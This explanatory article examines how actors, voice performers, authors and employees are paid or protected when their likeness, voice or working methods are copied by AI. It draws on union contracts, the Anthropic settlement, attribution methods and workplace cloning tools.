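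The change guarantees a fee for an independently created replica, which previously had no guaranteed fee, with residuals where a human performer would qualify for them. But the Association of Talent Agents gives the minimum only as "the day performer rate". If that means one day's pay for the whole use, Lind could get $1,283 for three days' work. If the rate applies to each day, she would get $3,849, the same as for an employment-based replica. The 2023 wording on reusing an employment-based replica in another film is similarly unclear.

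Under the same-film rule, using a replica can cost a studio more in wages than hiring the actor in person. Lind's day on set plus three replica days would cost $5,132, while the minimum for hiring her for a week is $4,456. The studio might still save on crew, locations and travel. It might also save on wages when an actor's scenes are spread across the schedule, because its estimate of replica days leaves out overtime and the paid days between scenes.

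The producer makes that estimate in good faith, using objective criteria. If it decided that the scenes would have taken Lind two days, its total wage bill would fall to $3,849, less than the weekly rate. The union can take a dispute over the number of days to arbitration, but only if someone notices that the estimate is too low.

Some performers get nothing extra when a studio uses their digital replica, because their pay already covers the work. An actor with a major role in a one-hour television episode receives a minimum of $11,290 for up to eight days. If she works three days and the studio uses her replica for work that would have taken her three more, the total is within the eight days and she gets no additional pay. Studios also owe nothing extra for using a replica to change a scene the actor performed herself, for example by moving her from the front seat of a car to the back. Actors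 on Schedule F terms have to negotiate any additional payment themselves. For feature films, the 2023 agreement applied these terms to actors guaranteed at least $65,000, and raised the threshold to $80,000 for contracts signed about a year or more after ratification.

Extras have the weakest terms. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, an extra's pay for creating a replica also covers its use in the same film. The studio may not use the replica to avoid hiring her for work she would otherwise have got, and it must still hire people to fill the number of extras that the contract covers in each scene. Beyond that number, it can add her replica to any number of crowds in the film without paying her more, provided she has consented to the use.

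### Synthetic performers

A synthetic performer resembles no identifiable person, so there is nobody to ask for consent. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. In 2023 the studios agreed to notify the union if they wanted to use a synthetic performer in place of a human one, and to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". A studio that negotiated in good faith could therefore comply without paying anything.

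In the 2026 agreement, producers say they do not intend to cast a synthetic performer in a human role that a person would otherwise play unless the performer brings "significant additional value" to the film. If the studio wanted Tilly Norwood to play the radio presenter instead of Lind, it would have to notify the union, bargain on a strict schedule, and show that Norwood brought significant additional value compared with both a human performer and a digital replica of one.

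If the two sides failed to agree, the union could go to arbitration and seek more than a human would have earned in the role. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the whole process to take about a month, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. A production would have to allow for that time when booking stages, locations and cast.

Producers often say they need a synthetic performer for a stunt that is too dangerous or physically impossible. Crabtree-Ireland replies that a replica of a union member could do the same thing, and that there is "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". If he is right, producers will rarely be able to justify choosing a synthetic performer over a replica because of what it can do. He did suggest that a character who is artificial in the story might be a legitimate case.

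The agreement does not define "significant additional value". A studio might argue that casting Norwood added value to the film because the savings paid for a much better storm sequence. The union would presumably reply that the value has to come from the performance. An arbitrator could reasonably accept either reading, and the first decision may matter more than the 2026 wording.

The rules for synthetic performers also would not apply if the studio hired an actor to voice a computer-generated presenter, because the definition excludes characters with a human voice. The studio could then give the presenter an invented face instead of hiring someone to appear on screen.

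### Why there is no levy

The union had been expected to ask for a simpler term, under which a producer who used a synthetic performer would pay into a fund what it would have paid a union member for the role. This would remove the saving on wages. The union's advertising contract includes a version of this payment, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax". Two studio sources told TheWrap that the payment was a "nonstarter" in film and television because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Studios have generally resisted contract terms for technology with no established pattern of use.

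By itself, that is a fairly weak argument against a levy, since the studios would pay nothing for something they never do. It makes more sense as an objection to setting a price too early. The agreement lasts four years instead of the usual three, and a studio that expects to use synthetic performers by 2029 may not want to set the price in 2026. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) reports that the studios proposed the longer term for stability, and that the union accepted only after the studios had made it worthwhile for members.

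Crabtree-Ireland argues that the agreed process will discourage studios anyway, because they do not know how an arbitrator will rule and "uncertainty is itself a deterrent". How much it deters them depends on the likely damages. Suppose a human would have earned $3,849 for the role, and the studio thinks the union has a one-in-three chance of winning. Damages would have to exceed $11,547 for the expected cost to be higher than a levy equal to the actor's pay. Delay and legal fees would add to that cost, and for a small part they could easily exceed the levy. For a leading role, a studio might decide the risk was worth taking.

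Bargaining over individual cases also lets the union learn how studios want to use the technology. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that these discussions could lead to more concrete terms in the next contract. Her firm's *AI Issues With Talent and Production Roundtable* (2026) describes the new test as stricter than the earlier duty to notify and bargain.

### Can an actor afford to refuse?

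Lind can refuse a scan, but the producer can then hire someone else. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) tells members that "the short answer is yes" on whether a producer can turn down an actor who will not consent to a replica. The union argues in defence that producers could always do this, and that they used to be less open about making scanning a condition of employment. An actor now gets notice and can decide whether she still wants the job.

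Notice is useful, particularly for actors who would once have learned about a scan on set, but it gives Lind little bargaining power over a one-day part that many other people could play. Unlike a star, who can tell the studio to drop the replica clause, an extra who objects may not get the booking. California's AB 2602 does not solve this problem, because it allows replica clauses where a union agreement already addresses them.

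To discourage unnecessary requests, the 2026 agreement now requires a producer to have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan a performer, though the producer does not automatically have to tell her the reason. This should rule out scanning a whole cast just to build a library. It will probably not stop many other scans, since a producer can nearly always say that it might need to repair a scene later.

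The rules on timing and pay probably protect Lind more. A studio cannot make this part conditional on her consent to replicas in unrelated future films. When it asks about another film, she can refuse without losing the job she already has, although she may worry about annoying an employer. The studio also has less reason to pressure her into accepting a replica if it costs as much per day as she does. The pay rule does not help an extra whose replica stays in the background of the same film, because the studio can use the replica there without further payment.

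The 2023 rules limited remedies for replica violations to money. If a studio ignores an actor's objection to what her replica does in a scene, she could win damages under the contract, but the studio may still release the film with that scene in it.

### Licensing performances to train AI

The contract gives actors much less protection when a studio licenses their performances as training material. If an outside company pays the studio for the right to train a generative AI system on those performances, the studio must notify the union in writing. The union can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The studio does not need the performers' consent for the licence, and the clause does not guarantee them a share of the money.

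Even the duty to notify applies only when the outside company is unaffiliated with the producer and its AI system is commercially available to the public. The clause would not cover a studio that trained a model on its own films, let a sister company do so, or had an outside supplier build a private model for its use. Those private systems could be just as useful as a public one for making synthetic performers.

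In the 2023 agreement, producers had already agreed to meet the union regularly to discuss payment, again "if any", for footage used to train systems that would create synthetic performers for new films. The 2026 clause also requires producers to disclose particular licences. This is more useful than a general discussion because the union can ask what the studio is selling and for how much. But the union may have to sign a confidentiality agreement first, so its members might not learn whether their own work was included.

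Studios can reply that they own the footage, and SAG-AFTRA agrees. It told members in 2024 that an employer legally owns everything created when they work on a film, including their replicas. But it also pointed out that ownership can come with conditions. A studio needs an actor's consent, and has to pay her, to reuse a clip of her in a new production, even if it owns the original film. The union could seek a similar rule for training, and knowing what studios charge for these licences would help it propose a fee. Until it wins such a rule, the studio decides whether to license Lind's performances.

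The contract also does little about how the outside company's model is used after training. If a stranger used that model to generate a presenter who looked like Lind, neither the stranger nor the AI company would normally have signed the union's contract, so she would have to rely on her right of publicity, which varies by state.

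## How is payment set in games, advertising, voice licensing and publishing?

Film studios usually pay for a replica by the number of days the actor would have worked. Other industries also use one-off fees, royalties and shared pools, and advertisers pay a levy on synthetic performers. The choice of method matters most when nobody can predict how much work a replica will do, because the methods differ in who bears the risk.

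### One-off fees

In November 2024, HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a book to let a technology company train AI models on their work. The publisher would keep another $2,500. The licence would last three years, and authors could refuse. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, thought the publisher's half was far too large.

The licence limited how much of a book's wording the models could reproduce, but not how closely they could imitate its style. An author who accepted would receive the same $2,500 whether the models learned almost nothing from her book or learned to write just like her. But the fee would be certain, and she would not have to trust anyone's count of how often the models draw on her work.

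### Pay matched to the work replaced

SAG-AFTRA's video game contract bases payment for a voice clone on its output. The union's members struck against major game companies in July 2024, largely over AI, and suspended the strike in June 2025. They approved the new contract with 95% of the vote, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members* (2025). The contract runs through October 2028.

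A game company that uses an actor's voice clone owes her one session fee for every 300 lines the clone speaks, at about ten words a line, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement Regarding AI Speech Technology* (2025). She earns 20 session fees if the clone speaks 6,000 lines. She could not easily count the lines herself, since players may hear different dialogue depending on their choices. The company must send her a report within 90 days of the game's release showing how it calculated her pay, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*.

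Line counts work less well if the clone makes up dialogue while people play. The contract sets separate minimum rates for this "real-time generation". In their *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025), made a month before the strike ended, the companies offered at least seven and a half times the minimum rate. A fixed sum like this requires no counting, but the actor earns no more if the character talks with ten million players than if the game fails.

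Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) notes that, except for real-time speech, the contract also lets a company negotiate any price for replicas made from outside material, such as a podcast interview, or by prompting a model with the actor's name. The company still needs the actor's consent. A studio might save money by cloning an actor from her interviews instead of its own recordings of her.

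Advertisers pay more for a replica than for the actor in person. Under the commercials contract published by SAG-AFTRA (2025), an actor whose replica gives a new performance receives one and a half session fees for each commercial, plus the usual fees for showing it. She also receives "holding fees" wherever they would apply to a live performance. These are regular payments that keep a commercial available and stop her from working for a competitor. The advertiser can deduct one session fee from what it owes for showing the commercial, so the premium is effectively about half a session fee. This is small compared with the cost of a shoot and will not stop an advertiser from choosing the replica for convenience.

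Ray (2026) reported in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* that voice actors in television animation ratified new contracts on 29 October 2026, with 94.5% in favour. Pay rises by 3% a year, or about 12.6% over the four years. Lang (2026) reported in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* that the AI terms adopt the improvements in the union's 2026 live-action agreements and keep animation-specific provisions. An animation actor whose voice a studio clones should therefore be in a similar position to a film actor who has a digital replica.

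### Royalties and shared pools

A royalty rises with use or sales. The speech company ElevenLabs lets people offer clones of their own voices to its customers, and pays them according to how much text customers turn into speech with each clone. The voice's owner therefore earns the same from a bestselling audiobook as from an unsold one of the same length.

SAG-AFTRA reached an agreement in 2024 with Narrativ, an online marketplace where advertisers can license actors' voice clones. Actors set their own price for each advertisement, but it can't be lower than the union's minimum for audio commercials. They can also turn down individual advertisements.

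Advertisers have long paid use fees, which resemble royalties and depend on where a commercial runs and for how long. SAG-AFTRA's audio commercials contract (2025) applies these fees to voice clones. A year's use on websites, social media and music streaming services costs about $1,600 at the rates for the contract's first year, on top of the session fees. The advertiser pays again for a second year, but the fee doesn't depend on how many people hear the advertisement.

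"Dynamic" audio advertising, which can involve many versions of one message, has a special arrangement. The *2025 2028 AI Dynamic Audio Waiver Year One* (2025), from the Joint Policy Committee, which negotiates for advertisers and their agencies, sets a rate of $577.50 for a one-hour recording session. It requires further session fees when the advertiser uses the actor's clone to generate commercials. Without those fees, an advertiser could use one recording session to produce new commercials for years.

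A pool is more practical when many people contribute to one model. SAG-AFTRA's 2024 agreement with Ethovox, a company building a general voice model from actors' recordings, promises the actors session fees and a continuing share of revenue, so they are paid even if the model fails and earn more if it succeeds. Each actor's total depends on how much the company earns and how the actors' share is divided.

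### Does advertising have a "Tilly Tax"?

Under the commercials contract that members ratified in May 2025, the money goes to the union's health and retirement plans, not directly to the actor who would otherwise have got the part.

If a commercial uses a synthetic performer alongside a human in a leading role, the advertiser owes the benefit plans one and a half session fees, the benefit contributions on those fees, and the contributions it would have owed on a human's use and holding fees. It does not owe the use and holding fees themselves, according to the Joint Policy Committee's *Joint Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Regarding the 2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts* (2025).

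In SAG-AFTRA's *2025 Commercials Contracts* (2025), the union told members that the deal had "removed economic advantages" of using synthetic performers. For a commercial that runs widely, the levy does not achieve this by itself. A year's streaming use pays a human in a leading role $10,000. Suppose the session fee is $800, the contribution rate is the standard 23.5%, and there are no holding fees or credits:

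- Hiring the human costs ($800 + $10,000) × 1.235, or $13,338.
- The levy comes to $1,200 × 1.235 plus $10,000 × 0.235, or $3,832.

The synthetic performer costs less than a third as much as the human. More generally, if the session fee is *S* and the use fees are *U*, the human costs 1.235(*S* + *U*) and the levy is 1.8525*S* + 0.235*U*. The two are equal when *U* is about 0.62*S*. On these assumptions, the levy makes a synthetic performer more expensive than a human only if the use fees are less than about $494, which would mean the commercial hardly runs.

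To close this gap, the contract also bars advertisers from using a synthetic performer "primarily or materially for reasons of economy". If they do, they must pay the plans everything a human would have earned, including use and holding fees. The principle is sensible, but the penalty is weak, because an advertiser that gets caught pays roughly what it would have paid a human, and one that avoids detection pays only the levy. In film and television, by contrast, an arbitrator can award more than a human would have earned. Motive would also be hard to prove, since an advertiser can nearly always find a creative reason for its choice.

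Commercials with no human in a leading role are harder to price. The contract allows synthetic performers only alongside human principals, except in commercials that use synthetic performers exclusively. For those, the advertiser and the union negotiate a contribution, "if any", so an advertiser that replaces its whole cast could in theory pay less than one that replaces a single actor. The Joint Policy Committee tells advertisers to be ready to explain why they are not hiring any human principals.

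An advertiser needs a real actor's consent to create a synthetic performer by typing her name into a prompt or uploading her picture. It must also pay her at least one session fee, even if nobody would recognise her in the result, but it then owes no levy.

### What unions have agreed about training and AI drafts

The commercials contract goes further than the film contract on training. An advertiser may not use performances made under the contract to train generative AI, or let anyone else do so, without the union's consent. The contract sets no price for that consent, so the union could demand payment in return. But an advertiser that transfers its rights in a commercial is no longer responsible for what the new owner does with it.

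The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, has protected writers' pay without setting a payment for AI training. Under the AI terms in its 2023 contract, a studio cannot reduce a writer's initial pay because it gave her an AI-generated script. It must tell her if material it gives her came from AI, and it cannot require her to use AI software. The Guild also reserved the right to argue that training AI on its members' scripts is unlawful. Guild members approved a new four-year contract on 24 April 2026, according to *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026).

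British performers were still trying to win comparable protection at the end of 2025. In an indicative ballot that December, more than 99% of the members of the performers' union Equity who voted said they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure AI protections. The ballot tested support and did not authorise industrial action. The union had no existing price for scans to cite, but a production that needs scans may have to agree one if its whole cast refuses.

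### The Anthropic settlement

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, the largest payment to authors so far, compensates them for pirated copies of their books. It received final court approval in July 2026, with about $101.5 million set aside for the authors' lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. It covers roughly 480,000 books, or about $3,100 a book before lawyers' fees and $2,900 after. Authors often have to share this with their publishers.

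The payment resulted from Judge Alsup's ruling of June 2025. He held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse Anthropic for downloading millions of pirated books to build a permanent library. A jury could have awarded between $750 and $150,000 per book if it found that Anthropic had infringed wilfully. Even the minimum would have totalled $360 million across the books at stake, so Anthropic had good reason to settle.

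The payment per book in Anthropic's settlement with authors did not depend on how well Claude could imitate an author's style. If Anthropic had bought and scanned a book before training on it, it owed the author nothing, although the model would have learned the same sentences. The settlement does not license future training, and authors kept any claims about what Anthropic's models produce.

The $3,000 settlement payment is therefore not the market price of a book for AI training. The HarperCollins offer is a better guide to that price because it was for permission in advance. It offered $5,000 a book for three years, including the publisher's half, which was more than the settlement paid for books that Anthropic had already taken. Neither figure can be used to work out what a novelist should charge for a model made to write like her.

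### Forty books read by one clone

Suppose a publisher uses a clone of Hester Lind's voice to narrate 40 books a year. Each book has 90,000 words, or about 540,000 characters, and lasts ten hours. Lind normally charges $250 for each hour of finished audio, which comes to $2,500 a book. The other assumptions are:

- **One-off fee:** the publisher pays seven and a half times her fee for one book and can use the clone as much as it likes for a year.
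- **Matched pay:** it pays her usual $2,500 for every book.
- **Royalty:** each audiobook sells 1,000 copies, the publisher receives $6 a copy, and Lind gets 10% of that.
- **Pool:** a platform divides $1 million a year among voices by hours of narration, and all the other voices together narrate 39,600 hours.
- **Levy:** the publisher replaces her clone with an invented voice and pays a fund 1.5 times her fee, plus 23.5% in benefit contributions.

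The table shows Lind's own income for a year if the publisher uses the voice for 20, 40 or 80 books. These amounts are not forecasts, and changing the assumed rates could change how they rank.

| Method | 20 books | 40 books | 80 books |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off fee | $18,750 | $18,750 | $18,750 |
| Matched pay | $50,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Royalty on sales | $12,000 | $24,000 | $48,000 |
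| Share of a pool | $5,025 | $10,000 | $19,802 |
| Levy | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A one-off fee stays the same however much the publisher uses the clone, so the publisher may overpay for light use and Lind may be underpaid for heavy use. She earns about $938 a book if there are 20 books but only $234 if there are 80. She would be wise to limit the number of books or keep the licence short.

Matched pay protects Lind if use grows, but her income halves if use halves. It can also pay her for work she could never have done herself. If each finished hour takes three hours to record and correct, 80 books would take 2,400 hours, more than a full-time year. The publisher might object to paying full price for books Lind could not have narrated. But the clone may have taken those books from another narrator, and a discount would encourage the publisher to give it even more work.

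The rate also has to come from the right industry. At the video game rate of about one session fee per 3,000 words, each book would cost 30 session fees. If the session fee were $1,000, Lind would earn $30,000 a book, twelve times her usual price. Game actors take much longer to record the same number of words because they record short, separate lines, often in several versions.

Under the royalty, Lind shares the publisher's risk. If each of the 40 books sells 100 copies, she earns $2,400 in total, although the clone does the same amount of narration however many copies sell. A royalty based on text length would protect her from poor sales but could pay very little. At an assumed 3 cents per 1,000 characters, she would earn $16.20 a book, or $648 for the year. To match her usual fee, the rate would have to be about $4.63 per 1,000 characters, many times what speech companies typically charge.

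The pool makes her income depend on decisions that have nothing to do with her. If use of her clone doubles and everyone else's stays the same, her income nearly doubles. If everyone's use doubles and the pool stays at $1 million, she still gets $10,000 for twice as much narration. Setting the pool as a percentage of revenue would prevent this only if the platform's revenue grew along with use.

Under the levy, the fund would receive $185,250 for the 40 books, but Lind would get nothing unless the fund's rules entitled her to a benefit. The publisher would pay more than it would have paid her, so it might keep using her clone. If it stopped, the fund would gain from each booking she lost. A levy may protect narrators well as a group, but it does not replace her income.

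A mixture would probably suit Lind best, such as a guaranteed minimum plus a payment for each book. The minimum would protect her if use fell, and the per-book payment would give her a share if it grew. She would still need access to the publisher's records, since every method except the one-off fee depends on accurate counting.

### Why influence on a general model is hard to price

A platform that sells Lind's voice clone knows when a customer uses it, because the customer selects her voice. Using a general model creates no such record, because its output depends on parameters that training adjusted using everyone's work at once. Paying contributors by influence therefore requires estimating how the model would have differed without each person's work.

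The simplest approach is to remove one person's work, retrain the model and measure how much worse it gets. This can give an absurd answer when people contribute similar work. Suppose a voice model would be worth $100 whether it learned from Lind, from another narrator who sounds much like her, or from both. Removing either narrator's work changes nothing, so each would receive $0, although removing both would destroy the model's value.

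The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this result. It considers every order in which contributors could join and pays each person the average value they add at the moment they join. In this example Lind adds $100 if she comes first and nothing if she comes second, so each narrator gets $50. For a set *N* of *n* contributors, where *v*(*S*) is the value of a model trained on a group *S*, contributor *i* receives

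φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every group *S* that does not include *i*.

An exact calculation requires training a separate model on every possible group of speakers and finding each model's value. With 20 narrators, that means more than a million models. Alania-2, the Turkish speech system, learned from nearly 20,000 clusters of speakers. Even with an exact calculation, most people's shares might be tiny. If $1 million were divided equally among 20,000 speakers, each would get $50.

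Engineers therefore use approximations. Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how an output would change if one training example had slightly more weight. They can help identify examples that made an output more likely. They are less reliable for estimating the effect of leaving out an author's complete works, because that is a much larger change and the estimates for large models involve further shortcuts.

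Other tools search the training data for the recordings or passages most similar to an output. Similarity is easier to measure than influence, but it does not prove influence. A model might produce a voice like Lind's after learning from other narrators who sound like her, and a similarity score could then credit her for recordings that barely affected the result. Even if the training data included none of her work, the output could closely match her published audiobooks. That match might support a claim that the model imitated her, but it would not show that the company had trained on her work.

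Even with a perfect measure of influence, setting a price would require deciding whether *v* measures the company's revenue, the quality of the speech or the number of customers, and how much of the total should go to contributors. For example, a rare accent might add little revenue but make the model usable for a whole community. Payment by measured influence would also give people a reason to upload near-copies of their work, or whatever else the formula rewarded.

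For a general model, a session fee plus an agreed share of revenue, as at Ethovox, is easier to check than a payment based on each person's influence. It is less precise, but contributors know the terms before they record. When a company builds a clone from one person's recordings, it doesn't need to estimate influence and can pay her each time someone uses the clone.

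## What protects employees whose way of working is copied?

In the United States, an employee usually has no clear right to stop her employer from turning her old chats and documents into an AI agent, though she may have a claim if the agent uses her voice or name. Data protection law in Europe and China restricts what the employer can collect. Nobody has shown that such an agent can do a skilled person's job, and the best-known example handles only simple tasks.

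### A four-hour project

Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published colleague.skill on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2026, after building it in four hours. He said he wanted to preserve what a team loses when someone leaves, but he presented the project partly as a joke. Its slogan was about turning "cold farewells into warm Skills", and users could pick a preset personality such as "Alibaba flavor" or "old-school state enterprise". More than 10,000 people had bookmarked it within five days, according to City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026). By late May about 18,500 had, and a public gallery listed 215 skills. Zhou and colleagues caution that these numbers don't measure how well the skills work.

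Suppose an engineer, Nora Feld, leaves a payments company, and a colleague feeds her review comments, incident notes and chats into the tool. The tool creates one file on her work and another on her manner. The work file might include an instruction for an agent to check authentication and the exposure of sensitive data first. The manner file might include a note that she asks a question when she disagrees. The company can use either file without the other.

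The files can contain only what Feld typed or what her colleagues say about her. They miss the problems she noticed and fixed without comment, and they gain nothing new from her after she leaves. Corrections can also make them less accurate. If a manager who always found Feld too cautious tells the tool that "she would approve this", the tool records the manager's opinion as Feld's. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this risk of bias.

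### What employers have done

The best-known copy of an office worker is an agent that a gaming company in Shandong province built from the chats and documents of a human resources specialist who had resigned. The agent answers routine questions, drafts meeting invitations and makes spreadsheets. City News Service reported that the specialist had agreed to be copied and found it "kind of fun", while a colleague called the agent "a bit dumb". Hou (2026) reports in *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* that the agent introduces itself as the former employee's digital avatar. Neither report names the company or the specialist, and they differ on whether the specialist is a man or a woman, so the details may not be reliable.

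*When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working*, by Luo, Tang and Han, describes a video editor, identified as Li Yao, whose company cloned her voice without giving her a choice. She had recorded voice-overs as part of her job. She found out about the cloning nearly a year after she resigned, when former colleagues told her they were still hearing her voice in the company's advertisements. She now spends her evenings scrolling through short videos to collect evidence. When a platform deletes one advertisement, a new version soon appears.

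Some employers copy a team's practice without singling anyone out. An engineer at a cloud company in Seattle told Luo and colleagues that the team had written its shared security rules into skills, which make the first check of new code. This kind of pooling also has the best evidence behind it. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers who received an assistant trained on the conversations of successful staff. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained most. The successful workers had in effect trained their colleagues, but the assistant was not a copy of any one of them.

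Meta also wanted to teach AI agents general skills, such as how people use dropdown menus. In April 2026 it began installing software on its American employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional images of the screen. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when an employee asked about opting out, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that there was "no opt out on your work provided laptop". That same week Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people.

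More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme. In June Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks. It then halted the programme after an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the data, which included private conversations. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported in September that the programme was still suspended and would be optional if Meta resumed it. Meta has not said whether it trained any models on the recordings.

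Meta employees feared that they were training their replacements. The company did explore cutting some teams by up to 60%, but it cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents underdelivered, as Stan reported in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026).

Other stories are harder to check. Bored Panda's *AI Clone Replaces Employee* retells an online post by someone who had recorded training videos, then found an AI instructor with their face and voice. The employer allegedly eliminated the job and made the worker choose between severance and keeping their likeness. Current tools could create such an instructor, but one anonymous post is not good evidence that an employer did. Hou, citing unnamed industry insiders, writes that some companies make staff submit skills. That claim has better support, because Luo and colleagues describe an intern at a large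 technology company who had to hand over AI skill projects when she left.

### How workers have responded

Within days of colleague.skill going viral, Deng Xiaoxian, a product manager with a law degree, released a tool to counter it, called anti-distillation.skill. An employee whose manager has asked her to write down her know-how can keep the original document and use the tool to produce a version that looks professional but lacks the useful parts.

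Hou's newspaper, China Daily, tested the tool on advice about writing features. The original advice was to open with a character in a specific scene and let the character's dialogue or a decision reveal the wider theme. The tool reduced this to the observation that openings vary with the intended effect, which is true but doesn't help anyone write a feature.

The tool protects only what the company does not already have, so it would not remove six years of Feld's chats from the company's servers. An employee who deliberately submits hollow documents could lose her job if her manager notices, and her successor may have to work from them. A milder tool, keep-a-hand.skill, helps workers decide which standard procedures to give up and which kinds of judgement to keep to themselves.

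Most workers may be willing to share if someone asks. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 61 professionals a simulated problem from their own field, such as an employee's private complaint about a manager. Software turned their solutions, reasoning and chats with simulated coworkers into a skill, and the professionals decided whether to release any of this material to a company repository. Thirty of 31 agreed when the repository was for human professionals, and 23 of 30 when it was for AI systems.

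The difference is statistically significant, but the sample is too small to show how large the difference is, and nobody's job was at stake. Even so, about three-quarters of the second group said yes to AI, so a rule requiring consent would probably leave employers with plenty of material.

### Chen's "rights mirage"

In *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning* (2026), Yang Chen, a law professor at City University of Hong Kong, argues that employees appear to have many legal protections but get no meaningful control from any of them. Chen calls this a "rights mirage". Feld's case would illustrate this if she lived in the United States and wanted her old employer to stop using the agent.

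Chen argues that privacy law covers only narrow forms of intrusive collection. Feld wrote her messages on work accounts that her employer was probably entitled to read. Data protection law is broader, but Chen considers it fragmented and uneven. Meta, for example, recorded staff in the United States but, according to Platformer, could not do so in Europe.

An American employer normally owns the copyright in what employees write as part of their jobs, including Feld's review comments. Even if she owned the copyright, it would not cover her method of finding faults.

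Trade secret law lets employees take their general skill, knowledge and experience to a new job. This helps Feld if her old employer sues her for using what she knows, but it does not give her a claim when the employer uses the same knowledge. The company might even treat the skill file as its own trade secret.

State **right of publicity** laws may help an American in Li Yao's position, whose voice was used by an advertiser. Feld would have a weaker case because hardly anyone could recognise her from the order in which she checks code. Her case would be stronger if the company named the agent after her, though a court might not regard an internal tool as a commercial use.

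Feld could in theory have negotiated a contract clause against copying, but the employer writes the contract, and she may have accepted a broad clause allowing it on her first day because she needed the job. Chen objects that contract law treats this unequal bargain as consent.

The argument is persuasive for working methods in the United States, but weaker for cloned voices and for Europe, where the law seems to have kept Meta's software off employees' computers. European rights still have gaps. Ekelhart and colleagues note that the right to obtain a portable copy of one's data covers only personal data the person provided. Feld might get a copy of her messages but not the skill file that software derived from them. Her right to have data erased also has exceptions, such as for records the employer must keep by law.

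### The employer's case

Employers can reply that they have already paid for all this. Feld reviewed the company's code on the company's time, and learned much of what she knows from colleagues the company also paid. If she had written a manual on code review, her employer could have used it for decades without owing her more, and few people would object. Ekelhart and colleagues accept much of this argument. They point out that the company also pays for the systems and has duties to its clients, and conclude that neither side can simply claim to own the result.

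The comparison with a manual works less well for chats. Feld would have known she was writing a manual, and could have decided what to include or asked for a raise first. She wrote her chats to get through the day's work. She also agreed her salary before anyone expected software to keep applying her judgement after she left. A new employee who knows about the practice can at least try to bargain over it.

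Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing whom Hou quotes, distinguishes work data, which a company may own, from the broader abilities a person develops over years. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply to a skill file. Feld may have learned one check in a previous job and another from an outage at this company, but the file lists them together. The employer has a good claim to keep using a checklist that protects its code. Its claim to her name and conversational habits is much weaker, because the employer does not need them to find faults.

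### What Chinese law adds

Wang Tianyu, a labour law scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Luo and colleagues that under China's Civil Code, an AI imitation of someone's voice, image or even linguistic style may infringe personality rights if the public can recognise the person. Li Yao has a plausible claim because her former colleagues recognised her, and in the 2024 audiobook case the Beijing Internet Court accepted recognition by people in the relevant field. The same argument would not work for a checklist like Feld's, because nobody could be recognised from it.

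The Personal Information Protection Law applies earlier, when the employer collects and processes the data. Without an employee's consent, an employer generally has to show that it needs her data for a purpose such as managing staff. Payroll clearly qualifies, but lawyers disagree about clones of former employees. It is difficult to see why an employer would need a copy of someone to manage her employment after it ends. According to City News Service, Fu Jian, a lawyer in Henan, warned that chats, work emails and work habits all count as personal information, and that training AI on them without proper consent could lead to up to seven years in prison. Yu Zehui, another Chinese lawyer, told Luo and colleagues that a contract giving the company all "work products" does not automatically let it train AI on an employee's personal information indefinitely.

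### Proving it

A former employee may never find out that she has a claim. Feld loses access to the company's systems when she leaves, but the skill file stays there. Yu says that many companies will not admit to using a particular employee's data, and that it is equally hard to prove that a layoff was connected to that use. The few people who win such cases are usually celebrities, and even they often recover less than their legal costs. Li Yao could hear her own voice in public advertisements, but Feld would need a former colleague to tell her about the agent.

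Training a model on the material makes proof even harder. In an example from Ekelhart and colleagues, a support worker replaces an assistant's answer with one that grants a customer a hardship exception. The company logs both answers and saves the worker's version as an example for later replies. Engineers then use the pair to train an adapter, a small add-on to the model, and build it into the next assistant. The company can easily delete the log and the saved answer, but it can delete the adapter only as a whole, along with everyone else's corrections. The next assistant may keep granting the exception even though it stores none of the worker's words.

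### Which remedies would help?

Chen proposes regulating employee distillation rather than banning it, through notice, meaningful consent or bargaining, limits on use, compensation and collective governance.

Giving notice is inexpensive and would do the most to solve the problem of proof. It works best with the kind of record Ekelhart and colleagues propose, in which software logs who contributed each item, for what purpose, and which later systems use it. The company has to create this record as it goes along. If it waits until Feld asks, it may be unable to reconstruct what it took from her, even if it wants to cooperate. The record would also let the company give her a copy of her checklists, with client details removed, to keep when she leaves.

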